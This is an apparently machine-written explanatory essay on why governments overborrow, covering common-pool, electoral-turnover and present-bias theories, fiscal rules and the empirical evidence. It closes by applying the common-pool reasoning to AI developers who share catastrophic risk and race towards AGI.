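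The two voters could avoid the reversal by agreeing now to give the patient voter more say in later years. The impatient voter, who cares less about those years, would gladly accept. But when those years arrive, the impatient voter will care about them and want an equal say again, which nothing in a democracy prevents.

Yared uses the result to explain why debt has grown faster in ageing countries. Older people have fewer years left, and surveys find that they value fiscal responsibility less than younger people do. As their share of the electorate grows, the government becomes more short-sighted. This account fits the pattern that tax smoothing could not explain, but it holds only if older voters don't care enough about their children and grandchildren to offset their own shorter horizon.

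A group can be present-biased even if its members are equally patient. Hertzberg (2016), in *Time-Consistent Individuals, Time-Inconsistent Households*, showed this for a couple who share all their wealth. The partners discount the future in the same ordinary way, so they agree on how quickly to spend their money. Each cares about the other's consumption, but somewhat more about their own. Savings benefit both partners, while private consumption benefits mainly the spender, so each partner spends too much now.

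Let Δ measure the partners' selfishness, from 0 if each cares equally about both to 1 if each cares only about themselves. Let *S* be the sum of the discount factors for all the remaining years, δ + δ² and so on. With logarithmic utility, the best plan is to spend a fraction 1/(1 + *S*) of the couple's wealth this year. If all consumption is private, they actually spend

1 / (1 + S / (1 + Δ))

A single person with present bias would spend 1/(1 + β*S*). The two fractions are equal when β = 1/(1 + Δ), so two completely selfish partners behave like one person with a β of 0.5. To produce the β of 0.7 in the spending-cut example, each partner would have to give about 71% of the weight to their own consumption and 29% to the other's.

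Hertzberg pointed out this equivalence in a 2011 early draft of *Exponential Individuals, Hyperbolic Households*. The equivalence shows precisely how several patient spenders with a common pool can act like one impatient spender. The exact formula depends on logarithmic utility. Overspending can also occur with other utility functions, but only if the partners cannot enforce an agreement with each other.

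The effect can be large. A 2026 version of Hertzberg's paper models a couple who live for 50 years, with a Δ of 0.4 and a 40% weight on goods they share, such as housing and children. They spend 22% too much in the first year, and in each of the last five years they consume less than 51% of what they would have planned. They would give up 3.5% of their wealth to be able to commit to the best plan from the start.

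The incentive to spend too early is weaker for shared goods. When two partners share savings and one buys something for both, the purchase uses money that would also have benefited both, so that partner has no reason to buy it too early. For governments, this suggests that projects for particular groups cause more excess borrowing than services everyone uses.

Partners may also spend early to put money out of each other's reach. In the 2016 version, they can buy durable goods that only the buyer uses and that nobody can resell. In an example with two completely selfish partners, two periods and no interest, a good loses a fifth of its value after the first period. It provides services worth 1.8 over the two periods, but a partner would pay up to 2.6 for it from the common account. Ministers may have a similar motive to favour long contracts and programmes that their colleagues or successors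 would struggle to cancel.

Separate accounts stop a couple from overspending if neither partner expects ever to help the other. But if the richer partner will later support the poorer one, a partner who saves more will receive less help or have to give more. Hertzberg (2024) finds that the possibility of such transfers, or of both partners paying for something they share, brings the overspending back. Dividing a risk allowance among AI developers could have the same problem, because a developer that expects to receive part of a more careful rival's share has less reason to conserve its own.

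### Rules that leave room for emergencies

A government that knows it is present-biased may want a rule that restrains it, or at least its successors. But borrowing is sometimes the right response to a crisis, and no rule can describe every crisis in advance. Economists call this the trade-off between commitment and flexibility.

Suppose revenue is again 1 in each of two periods, and there is a one-in-ten chance that a crisis doubles the value of spending in the first period. A government that served its citizens would borrow a third of a period's revenue in a crisis and nothing otherwise. A government that gives its own current spending twice the proper weight would borrow 60% in a crisis and a third in an ordinary period. Anyone who sees a government borrow a third cannot tell whether it is responding to a crisis or following its bias.

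If only the government knows whether there is a crisis, the same limit must apply in both ordinary periods and crises. The best limit in this example is about 5% of revenue, which is close to ideal in ordinary periods but far too tight in a crisis. If the government instead gives its current spending only 1.2 times the proper weight, it would choose to borrow 9% of revenue in an ordinary period. The best limit then rises to a third of revenue, which allows the right response to a crisis.

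This agrees with the general theory. According to Yared, the best limit is tighter when the government's bias is stronger, and looser when its needs vary more in ways that outsiders cannot verify. If an independent council could confirm a crisis, the government could have a tight limit with an exception for emergencies. Such exceptions are most useful when bias is strong and shocks are large. However, the council's review takes time, and people may disagree about what counts as an emergency.

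All this assumes that the government obeys the rule, but Yared cites an IMF finding that governments comply with their fiscal rules only about half the time. In *A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility*, Halac and Yared (2025) therefore asked what could restrain a series of biased governments when no outside authority can punish them. Each government gives its own current spending too much weight but wants its successors to be responsible. Each also has private information about how badly it needs to borrow.

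In the best outcome governments can sustain, each one keeps to a deficit limit because breaking it would lead the next government to overspend too. In a severe crisis, a government may decide that the extra borrowing is worth that consequence, and a period of overspending begins. Governments then borrow even more than their own bias would suggest, because a large enough deficit brings back restraint. Running such a deficit is most attractive in a crisis, when the need to spend is greatest, so a crisis can start a period of restraint as well as end one.

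The punishment Halac and Yared describe is more credible than the threat among the five districts, which would all prefer to forgive a cheat. The next government carries out the punishment by spending more, which it is tempted to do anyway. In Chile, for example, one administration broke the country's fiscal rule in 2009, and the next continued to ignore it.

The threat works only if the governments' bias is large enough, since the prospect of mild overspending wouldn't deter them. Greater bias can therefore help sustain restraint, although it also makes each government want to borrow more. Halac and Yared describe the best outcome society could reach, but the same governments could also overspend permanently, and the model doesn't explain how they would avoid this.

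### How a limit on deficits reduces investment

Even a borrowing limit that governments always obey can reduce public investment. *Trading budget deficits for public investment* (Bergmann and Moretti, 2026) studies a present-biased government that can also invest to raise later revenue. Without a limit, the government borrows too much but invests the right amount, because good investments increase the total it can spend and borrowing lets it spend as much of that money early as it likes. Once a limit prevents this, the government can spend more today only by investing less.

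Suppose revenue is 1 in each of two periods, interest is zero, and an investment of *i* brings in √*i* in the second period. The best investment is 0.25, where the last unit invested brings in what it costs. A government without bias would borrow 0.375. With a β of 0.7 and no borrowing limit, the government still invests 0.25 but borrows 0.57. A borrowing limit of 0.375 reduces its investment to 0.17, and a balanced-budget rule reduces it to 0.07.

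The table compares results for citizens at three levels of bias. Each figure is the steady level of consumption that citizens would value as much as the consumption they actually get. The best possible result is 1.125.

| Rule | β = 0.7 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.107 | 1.061 | 0.839 |
| Borrowing limit of 0.375 | 1.117 | 1.100 | 1.034 |
| Balanced budget | 1.084 | 1.073 | 1.040 |

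With mild bias, a balanced budget is worse than no rule at all, because it prevents useful investment in order to avoid a fairly small excess. With severe bias, it is the best of the three, but only by a little. Bergmann and Moretti find more generally that a limit at the level an unbiased government would choose always does better than no limit. In their rough calibration to the US economy, a balanced budget is preferable to such a limit only when bias is high. This is useful because setting the limit doesn't require measuring the bias, although it does require working out what an unbiased government would borrow.

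If the government's bias is known, the deficit limit can be set more precisely. Under some further assumptions, it should be tighter when bias is stronger and looser when public investment is more productive. But a limit on the deficit alone cannot achieve the ideal result, because it cannot correct both excessive spending and the fall in investment that it causes.

Fiscal limits seem to reduce investment more when they are strict. Bergmann and Moretti cite two recent reviews that found at best limited evidence of reduced investment across all kinds of fiscal rules, many of which treat investment separately. But in an early study of US states, James Poterba found that strict pay-as-you-go requirements reduced capital spending by about 20% and other spending by 11%.

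A rule that exempted investment would avoid this problem if everyone agreed on what counts as investment. In practice the definition is vague, so a government that wants to spend more today can relabel ordinary spending as investment. Partly for this reason, Germany replaced a rule of this kind with a limit closer to a plain cap on deficits.

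## How well the evidence on public debt supports the three explanations

All three explanations of deficit bias predict that governments will borrow too much, so high debt alone cannot show which one is right. To tell them apart, economists look for places where one cause changes while the others stay the same, such as when more people come to share a bill or a party becomes more likely to lose the next election. These changes are easier to find among states and towns than among national governments, so most of the good evidence is local.

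### Whether larger legislatures spend more

In the five-district example, overspending gets worse as districts are added. Economists call this prediction the law of 1/*n*, and they can test it by comparing legislatures of different sizes if each legislator represents one district.

Gilligan and Matsusaka (1995), in *Deviations from Constituent Interests*, found that US states with more legislators spent more between 1960 and 1990. In *Fiscal Policy, Legislature Size, and Political Parties* (2001), they found an effect of almost the same size using census figures for 48 states in 1902, 1913, 1932 and 1942. Chen and Malhotra (2007), in *The Law of k/n*, collected similar results for councils and parliaments with a single chamber.

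| Legislatures compared | Difference in size | Difference in spending |
|---|---|---|
| Upper houses of US states, 1902–42 | One more seat | 0.38% more |
| Upper houses of US states, 1960–90 | One more seat | 0.43% more |
| US city councils, 1990 | 1% more seats | 0.11–0.32% more |
| County commissions in Georgia, 1992 and 1997 | One more seat | 4.2–8.5% more |
| Single-chamber national parliaments, 1971–89 | 1% more seats | 0.17% more |

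The effects are much weaker than in the five-district example, where 1% more districts would make each district spend 1% more. In the earlier period, the average upper house had about 36 seats, so one extra seat was a 2.8% increase. Spending therefore rose by only about 0.14% for each 1% increase in seats.

The law also seems to hold only for state senates. In both periods, the size of a state's lower house made no reliable difference, although its members represent districts too. Chen and Malhotra attribute this to overlapping districts. Each senate district usually contains several lower-house districts, and they assume that projects serve a whole senate district. Lower-house members from the same senate district then share the benefit of any project, so each has less reason to fight for it. Their model predicts that spending rises with the number of senators and falls with the number of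 lower-house members per senator, and they found this pattern in US states.

However, the same model would also predict more spending from a larger lower house if legislators could aim projects at a single lower-house district. Chen and Malhotra assumed that they could not, based partly on interviews with the offices of 26 legislators in Missouri and Iowa. The pattern also differs in national parliaments with two chambers, where higher spending is associated with a larger lower house. One explanation is that most national upper houses have little power over the budget. Both accounts are plausible, but researchers developed them after seeing results that the original theory had not predicted.

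A more serious problem is that nobody assigned these legislatures their sizes at random. Voters who want more public services may also want more representatives, and a large public sector may need more legislators to oversee it. Comparing each state only with itself at other dates reduces this problem. When Gilligan and Matsusaka did this for 1902–42, the effect shrank and mostly lost statistical significance. They point out that many states hardly changed the size of their legislature, so this method may have removed a real effect. Still, their result comes mainly from differences between states, which could have many causes.

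The details of the spending also give the common-pool account mixed support. In states with larger legislatures, the additional spending went mainly to schools and roads, which benefit particular places, as the account would suggest. But local governments rather than the states spent most of the additional money, and a town that pays for its own school is not drawing on a common pool.

These studies also provide little evidence about debt. In the 1902–42 data, states with larger upper houses both spent more and collected more revenue, by about the same amount. If these states overspent, they did so without borrowing, like the five districts.

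*Spatially Targeted Government Spending and Heterogeneous Constituent Cost Shares* (2009) tests the mechanism more directly, by looking at who pays rather than the number of legislators. If sharing the cost encourages spending, US states that contribute less to the common tax base should receive more spending on local projects, and the paper finds that they do. However, poorer states pay less tax and may also need more help, which could explain some of the relationship.

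### When more districts mean less spending

Some theorists doubt that the law of 1/n should be expected to hold. David Primo and James Snyder examined its assumptions in *Distributive Politics and the Law of 1/n* (2008) and found that it applies to projects whose benefits stay within one district, but can fail or even reverse when benefits spill over to other districts or when districts pay part of the cost themselves.

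Suppose the districts pay for flood defences that protect the whole country. Total spending of *G* brings a total benefit of 50 ln *G*, which the districts share equally, so the best total is 50. Each district pays a fifth of whatever it spends, and all of them share the rest. With five districts, one more unit of spending brings the district that spends it a benefit of 10/*G* and costs it 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36, so total spending is 27.8. With ten districts, the benefit is 5/*G* and the cost is 0.28, so total spending falls to 17.9. Each district has an incentive to leave the spending to the others, and total spending falls further below the best level as the number of districts grows.

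The best-known evidence against the law comes from Finland, where a national rule sets the size of each town council by population. The council increases from 17 to 21 members once a town has more than 2,000 residents, with further steps at larger populations. A regression-discontinuity design compares towns just below and just above a step. These towns should otherwise be much alike, so a difference in their spending probably comes from the size of the council.

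*Does the Size of the Legislature Affect the Size of Government?* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2011) tests whether larger councils spend more, using data from 391 Finnish municipalities between 1977 and 2002. In a simple comparison, councils with 10% more members spent 2.1% more, as studies usually find, or 1.6% more after adjusting for population, age and income. But when Pettersson-Lidbom used only the changes in council size that the law required, 10% more councillors reduced spending by 0.8–0.9%. At that rate, a town that went from 17 councillors to 21 would have cut its spending by just under 2%.

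The two methods therefore produce opposite results for the same towns, which is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons elsewhere. But the Finnish estimate also has weaknesses. Few towns were close to a step, so Pettersson-Lidbom had to combine data from all the steps and follow each town over time. Using only towns within 2.5% of a step gave nearly the same estimate, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero. In Sweden, where the law sets only a minimum council size and forced about 20 towns to change theirs, the estimates were also negative but far less precise.

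Pettersson-Lidbom suggests that more councillors can keep a closer watch on officials, who tend to want bigger budgets. Councillors in both countries are mostly part-timers with ordinary jobs, so extra members could improve oversight substantially. In Finland, larger councils reduced running costs and the number of public employees, both of which officials can influence considerably, but had no clear effect on investment.

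This result is weaker evidence against the common-pool account than it first appears. Finnish and Swedish councillors represent the whole town, so they have no district of their own to favour at the others' expense, and adding a councillor does not reduce anyone's share of the bill. The Finnish study is therefore good evidence about the effect of council size, but it hardly tests the effect of sharing costs.

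*The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending* (Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues, 2022) combined 30 studies from several countries and found no overall effect, though results varied widely. The prediction that larger legislatures spend more had moderate support in upper houses and single-chamber legislatures, but all four studies that used a regression-discontinuity design found that larger legislatures spend less. Freire and colleagues suggest that the prediction holds best where institutions resemble those in the original theory, with each legislator representing a separate area. Legislature size is too indirect a measure to settle whether sharing costs causes overspending.

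### Towns that borrowed before a merger

A merger between towns directly changes the share of a town's debt that its residents will pay. If a town will make up a tenth of the merged municipality, its residents will pay only about a tenth of any debt it brings. Until the merger takes effect, the town can still borrow on its own and spend the money on itself.

Sweden's compulsory town mergers provide an unusually good test of whether a coming merger leads towns to borrow more. When mergers are voluntary, a town with money troubles may look for a partner, so debt can cause the merger. Tyrefors Hinnerich (2009), in *Do merging local governments free ride on their counterparts*, studied the Swedish reform and found that towns ran up substantial debts at their future partners' expense.

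Jordahl and Liang (2010), in *Merged Municipalities, Higher debt*, found the same behaviour before an earlier wave of Swedish mergers, in 1952. Towns that could anticipate a merger increased their debt between 1948 and 1952. The increase was 52% of the new debt they issued, or 1.5% of their total revenue.

However, Swedish towns that were about to join a larger pool did not borrow more than the others. This counts against the theory, because in the two-period model of groups sharing a treasury, going from two groups to four raises borrowing from a third of the maximum to three-fifths. The towns may have understood that others would share their debts but not worked out how large their own share would be.

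Finnish towns responded more as the theory predicts. In *Common pool problems in voluntary municipal mergers* (2015), Tuukka Saarimaa and Janne Tukiainen studied the period between a decision to merge and the merger, when each town still controlled its own budget. Towns that would bear a smaller share of the cost increased their debt per resident more and used up more of their cash reserves. They spent the money mostly on investment and running costs. Because the mergers were voluntary, the towns may have differed in other ways, but Saarimaa and Tukiainen compared changes in each town's finances over time, which removes constant differences.

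Together, the merger studies are the strongest evidence that governments borrow more when others will share the repayment. But they don't completely separate this motive from the effect of political turnover. A small town that joins a large municipality will pay little of the debt, but it will also have little say over future spending. Its councillors are in much the same position as a party that expects to lose office, and may borrow to build a sports hall while they still can. Both motives are strongest in the smallest towns. A merger is also a brief opportunity with a known end date, so these studies are better evidence of how governments respond to a sudden incentive than of what they do year after year.

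### Elections and expected successors

The evidence on elections covers many more countries. Adi Brender and Allan Drazen compared 68 democracies over four decades in *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies* (2005). They found that deficits rose in election years during the first few elections in new democracies, but not in established democracies. They argue that voters are easier to impress with borrowed money when they have little experience of elections and little reliable information about the budget.

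Governments in established democracies may still change what they do before an election without running a larger deficit. Swedish and Finnish municipalities, for example, employed about 0.6 more full-time workers per 1,000 residents (roughly 1% more) in election years than in other years.

Researchers may also have overstated the effect of elections, because a study that finds an effect is easier to publish than one that finds none. In *Political Budget Cycles: Manipulation by Leaders versus Manipulation by Researchers?* (2019), Pierre Mandon and Antoine Cazals combined the estimates from 46 studies and concluded that leaders do use budgets to win elections, but much less than the published results suggest.

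Even a large election effect would do little to explain the long-run growth in debt, because the advanced economies whose debts have grown since the 1970s are mostly established democracies, where Brender and Drazen found no effect on the deficit.

Turnover theories instead predict that governments borrow more when they expect to lose office. Pettersson-Lidbom tested this on Swedish municipalities in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt* (2001). Right-wing governments that were certain to lose accumulated 15% more debt than they would have if certain to stay in office, while left-wing governments accumulated 11% less.

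This follows from Persson and Svensson's model of the stubborn conservative but does not fit Alesina and Tabellini's model, in which every government that expects to lose borrows more.

The difference matters because the two effects largely cancel out. If right-wing and left-wing governments were equally common and all of them were certain to lose, average debt would be only about 2% higher. The Swedish evidence therefore supports the idea that governments use debt against their successors, but gives little reason to think this makes debt grow over the long run. It also has the usual problem that governments' chances of losing are not randomly assigned. Local economic trouble can both increase a town's debt and turn its voters against the government.

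### Italian towns released from a borrowing rule

A change in Italian law allowed researchers to examine all three explanations in the same place. In 1999 the central government limited municipal deficits, and in 2001 it exempted municipalities with fewer than 5,000 residents. Veronica Grembi, Tommaso Nannicini and Ugo Troiano studied the effects of the exemption in *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?* (2016).

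They could not simply compare towns on either side of the 5,000 line, because other things change there too, including the mayor's salary. They therefore measured the gap between towns just below and just above the line before 2001, and subtracted it from the gap afterwards. The difference should be the effect of removing the rule.

The exempted towns went from a roughly balanced budget to a deficit of about 2% of their total budget. They used the money mainly to cut taxes rather than to spend more. This is good evidence that the towns had wanted to borrow and that the rule had stopped them. It doesn't by itself show that the borrowing was excessive, since some towns might have had good reasons for it.

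Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano then looked at which towns borrowed most. The deficit rose more in three kinds of town:

- **Towns with more political parties.** This is what the common-pool account predicts, because more groups share the budget.
- **Towns with older voters.** This fits the idea that a group becomes more short-sighted when more of its members have short horizons.
- **Towns where the mayor could run again.** This fits the idea that governments borrow to win votes, but not the idea that they borrow because they will soon be gone.

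Italian law limits how many terms in a row a mayor can serve, so some mayors knew they could not run again. In the simplest turnover model, these mayors should borrow the most, but they borrowed less than mayors who could run again. Their party might still have won with a new candidate, which would give a mayor who cares about the party less reason to leave debts behind. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a model in which politicians borrow mainly because they expect to leave office soon.

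These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main finding. The law determined which towns were free to borrow, but not which had older voters or more parties. Towns with older residents may also have shrinking economies or different public services. The Italian study therefore shows that removing the rule increased deficits, but gives only suggestive evidence about why.

### Borrowing in the laboratory

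In a laboratory, researchers can control who shares the cost and who holds power, as Marco Battaglini, Salvatore Nunnari and Thomas Palfrey did in *The Political Economy of Public Debt: A Laboratory Study* (2020). Their participants acted as legislators over two periods. In each period they bargained over how much to spend on a public good that benefited everyone and how much to give to individual districts. In the first period they could also borrow or save.

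The experimenters varied how many legislators had to approve a budget. A small majority can borrow to pay its own districts and leave part of the repayment to the legislators outside it. Its members also cannot be sure they will be in the majority in the second period. The design therefore combines shared repayment with the risk of losing power.

Groups that needed a larger majority borrowed less and invested more in the public good, as theory predicts. The political party in the five-district example had a similar effect. Participants also borrowed less when a bad economic shock in the second period was more likely, so their use of debt was partly a sensible way to even out good and bad times.

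But the groups borrowed less than the theory predicted. Many settled on a balanced budget in each period, apparently because it was an obvious point to agree on. Requiring a larger majority also made groups take longer to decide.

The experiment shows that political incentives can cause excessive borrowing even when nothing else differs between groups. It cannot establish how strong those incentives are in a real government, because the participants played for small sums, had no voters to please, and lacked politicians' years of practice in getting around a budget limit.

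### The long-run rise in debt

None of these local studies shows directly why national debts have grown for decades. Yared relies on broad comparisons between countries and over time to explain that growth. The clearest comparison covers 22 advanced economies, where differences in ageing account for about 55% of the variation in debt growth between 1980 and 2015. Debt grew by an estimated 12 percentage points of GDP for each extra percentage point in the elderly share of the population, but this estimate is fairly imprecise, with a plausible range of about 7 to 17.

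Correlations also support the other two explanations. Yared cites studies that found larger deficits in countries with more ministers, more polarised governments and proportional elections, all of which fit the common-pool account. Since the 1960s, parties of the extreme left and right have also won a growing share of the vote in advanced economies, and legislatures have become more fragmented. Elections have become closer, which fits the turnover account. Margins of victory in US presidential elections have shrunk since the mid-1980s, and governing parties in other advanced economies have had smaller leads too.

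Populations aged, politics became more polarised, elections became closer and debt grew at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the timing which of the first three trends caused the growth in debt. Causation may also run in several directions. Yared notes evidence that higher spending and taxes have contributed to political uncertainty over economic policy, and says the theories do not explain why polarisation increased.

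Even the link between ageing and public debt has several possible explanations. Older voters may care less about future taxes, as the theory of impatient groups suggests. Pensioners may also act as one large interest group drawing on a common pool, or parties in close elections may compete for pensioners' votes. All three would produce more debt in countries that age faster.

The explanations also have difficulty accounting for what governments spent the money on. In the United States, spending on Social Security, the public pension system, rose from 2.6% of GDP in 1968 to 4.9% in 2017, and spending on Medicare, the health care programme for older people, rose from 0.6% to 3.7%. These are national programmes, unlike the local projects in the common-pool model. Yared acknowledges that current theories do not directly address this shift towards spending on older people.

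Little of the borrowing seems to have paid for investment. Fatás and colleagues estimate that in advanced economies, an extra percentage point of GDP in debt goes with only 0.04 points more public investment. This is a simple correlation, but it makes the growth in debt harder to defend as a way to pay for roads and power stations that future taxpayers will use.

Yared's most important caveat is that, although the theories predict rising debt, it is unclear whether they can match how much it rose or how much the rise differed between countries. A rough calculation suggests that even a modest bias could matter a good deal. Suppose a national government has a budget of 40% of GDP and the same bias as the Italian towns, which adds 2% of its budget, or 0.8% of GDP, to its deficit every year. If the economy grows by 4% a year in money terms, this will eventually add about 20 percentage points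 of GDP to its debt. Average debt in the large advanced economies of the G7 rose from about 40% of GDP in the 1970s to over 80% in 2007, before the financial crisis. But nobody knows whether national governments have the same bias as small Italian towns, or whether it has lasted long enough to have this effect.

The common-pool explanation has the strongest causal evidence, because compulsory mergers changed who would pay without the towns choosing it. However, this evidence covers brief episodes in local government. Evidence from Swedish towns supports the turnover explanation, but turnover there led some governments to borrow more and others to borrow less. The claim that ageing makes governments short-sighted best fits the long-run growth in debt, but its causal evidence is the weakest because it is almost entirely correlational.

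## The view that AI developers overspend because the danger is shared

When Swedish towns expected to merge, they borrowed money for themselves and left their future partners to help repay it. Similarly, an AI developer that skips a month of safety testing keeps the extra revenue and the lead over its rivals, but a catastrophe would also harm those rivals and billions of people who own no part of the company. On this view, a risk allowance is a common pool, and developers would overspend it even if they all understood the danger perfectly.

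The argument doesn't apply to every AI risk. A coding assistant that deletes files will lose customers, so its developer bears much of the cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will lead developers to invest considerably in safety against many kinds of accident. But developers don't lose customers over a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and the paper argues that the leading companies neglect research on catastrophic risks. It also cites reports that they rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

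### Two shares of the loss

A developer's hazard externality is the danger it creates for others but does not take into account. Part of it falls on rival developers and the rest on everyone outside the industry. These two parts are easy to confuse, and the second is probably much larger.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the part of the danger that falls on rivals. Suppose three equal developers each create a third of the danger, and a catastrophe would ruin all of them. A developer that slows down alone for a month gives up a month of its own progress but reduces only the third of the danger it creates. If all three slow down together, each gives up the same month, and the danger from all three falls. In Gan's example, waiting a month reduces what a developer hopes to gain by 0.25%. Under a rule binding all three, the delay would be worthwhile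 if it lowered the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A developer deciding alone would accept the delay only if the same delay by everyone would lower the hazard by 0.75 points.

To isolate this incentive, Gan calculates what the developers would do if there were no prize for arriving first. In a scenario where full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, they would spend 55 months on the most dangerous stage and run a 12% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would spend 69 months and run a 6% chance. If full-speed development carries only a 25% chance, the risk is about 10% without the rule and 4% with it. Sharing the danger therefore at least doubles the risk, even before competition for a prize makes the developers go faster.

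But Gan's common rule counts only the developers' own losses, which may be a small share of the world's. In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost the world 10,000 units of value, and the owners of five developers would together bear 1% of this, or 20 per developer. Each percentage point of risk then has an expected cost of 100 to the world, 1 to the industry and 0.2 to a single developer. If a developer gains 0.2 ln *h* from running a risk of *h* percentage points, it adds risk until the gain from another point, 0.2/*h*, equals the cost per point that it takes into account.

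| Whose losses count | Expected cost counted, per point of risk | Total risk from five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer counts its own | 0.2 | 5% |
| The developers jointly count the industry's | 1 | 1% |
| Someone counts the whole world's | 100 | 0.01% |

An agreement among the developers removes four-fifths of the risk, but the remaining risk is still 100 times what would be best for the world. If their owners instead bore 10% of the world's loss, the five would take a total risk of only 0.5%, even without an agreement. Raising the industry's share of the loss from 1% to 10% would therefore reduce the risk more than an agreement among all five developers.

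In a human extinction, the industry would bear a tiny share of the loss. If the employees, executives and large investors of all the leading developers numbered 100,000, they would be about one in 80,000 of the dead.

The example ignores the public's gains from AI. A cure for cancer would help far more people than the developers who profited from it. If the public gained 99 times as much as the developers from each risky step, the 1% that the developers would agree on among themselves would be exactly right. The argument therefore holds only if the public's share of the danger is larger than its share of the benefit. This is most plausible when a developer takes a risk mainly to overtake a rival, because the public would otherwise have got much the same technology a little later.

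The two countries in Krogstrup and Wyplosz's model also had a problem at two levels, and competition within each country caused most of the excess debt. For AI, the outer level, between the industry and everyone else, is probably more serious, so an industry body that ended competition between developers could still accept far too much risk on their behalf.

### Racing towards a goal with negative value

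The danger can also be so great that winning the race is bad even for the winner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows why firms might race anyway. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger portion on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

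A simplified version with invented numbers reproduces this pattern. Equal firms share a fixed pool of resources, and each firm's chance of being first is its share of all the spending on speed. Safety research protects everyone. If the whole pool went to safety, AGI would be safe with a probability of 90%, and this probability falls in proportion as resources move to speed. The winner gains *V* = 100 if AGI is safe, and doom costs every firm *D* = 200. Leaving aside any benefit of getting AGI sooner, *N* firms spend this fraction of the pool on speed:

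(N − 1)V / (N(V + D))

| Firms | Spent on speed | Chance of doom | Expected value of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 25% | +25 |
| 3 | 22% | 30% | +10 |
| 5 | 27% | 34% | −2 |
| 10 | 30% | 37% | −11 |

With five firms, the expected value of being first is 0.66 × 100 − 0.34 × 200 = −2, yet none wants to stop. If one firm moved all its resources to safety, the chance of doom would fall from 34% to 29%, but the firm would give up its one-in-five chance of the prize. Its expected loss would rise from 55 to 58, while each of its four rivals would gain 14.

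Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size of this kind in their model. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm below that size and a negative one above it, but firms race in both cases. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that firms still race because others are racing and a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, described similar reasoning in remarks that Friedman (2025) quotes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. Musk had been reluctant to work on AI, but concluded that it was happening anyway and decided to be "a participant" instead of "a spectator".

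This could also explain why companies ask for limits that they don't adopt alone. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported one such appeal from a leading competitor. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that asks for a common rule may therefore be sincere, although one that only wanted to look responsible might say the same thing.

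A firm that can convincingly commit to caution may do some good alone, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too. Gan finds that this response can be weak. If one of three racing developers slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they devote to capabilities research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if the rule bound all three.

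In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to make doom less likely, but above the critical size doom becomes more likely. A limit on total computing power could therefore make a small market more dangerous. Limiting the share of computing power that goes to capabilities, as Larsen and Dean propose, acts more directly on the choice between speed and safety.

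Economists disagree about whether more developers always make the race more reckless. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyses rivals who each decide how tightly to restrict a technology, where the least restricted version determines the risk for all. A new competitor makes a small increase in recklessness less likely to decide who wins, without reducing what each of the others would lose in a catastrophe. Recklessness is therefore worst with exactly two rivals, if they value winning less than they fear the catastrophe.

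In Gan's model, the effect of a new developer depends on whether it adds danger. If the total danger stays the same and is split among more developers, each counts a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more reason to hurry. If the newcomer adds a full hazard of its own, sharing the danger gives the others no extra reason to hurry. The number of developers is therefore an unreliable guide to how much they will overspend. In either case, developers don't count the losses of people outside the industry.

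### Leaders who would die too

One objection is that the people who run AI companies have strong reason to be careful, because an extinction would kill them too. Many insiders seem to believe in the danger. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade.

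AI developers have a reason to be careful because they share the danger, but they bear only their own part of it. Polborn points out that people accept small risks of death in exchange for higher pay, which implies a value for a life, and uses $10 million as an example. An executive who valued their own life at that amount would accept a 0.1% chance of dying for more than $10,000. If all eight billion people ran the same risk and valued their lives at the same amount, the total cost would be $80 trillion. Even an executive who demanded a thousand times as much would accept the risk for $10 million, a modest sum for the founder of a company worth hundreds of billions.

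Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the same point with two rivals who could each deploy AGI. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of being safe, is worth 200 to whoever deploys it first and costs 10 to deploy, and a catastrophe costs each rival 200. The first to deploy expects

0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 200 − 10 = +30

The developer's expected gain of 30 already includes its own loss in full. Its rival expects to lose 80, so together they expect to lose 50, not counting losses to the rest of humanity.

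Competition can remove even the developer's own loss from the decision. If its rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, the developer faces the same 40% chance of catastrophe whether it goes first or second. The expected loss of 80 is the same in both cases and cancels out. The decision then depends only on whether the expected prize, 0.6 × 200, exceeds the cost of 10. Tan concludes that making the catastrophe worse would not deter either rival.

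This conclusion is too strong for many real decisions because it assumes that holding back changes nothing. If the rival would also wait, or would use the extra time to make its system safer, holding back reduces the developer's own risk and the loss no longer cancels. Gan's developers, for instance, count a third of the danger rather than none. The cancellation fits best at the end of a race, when a rival is ready to deploy and nothing will stop it.

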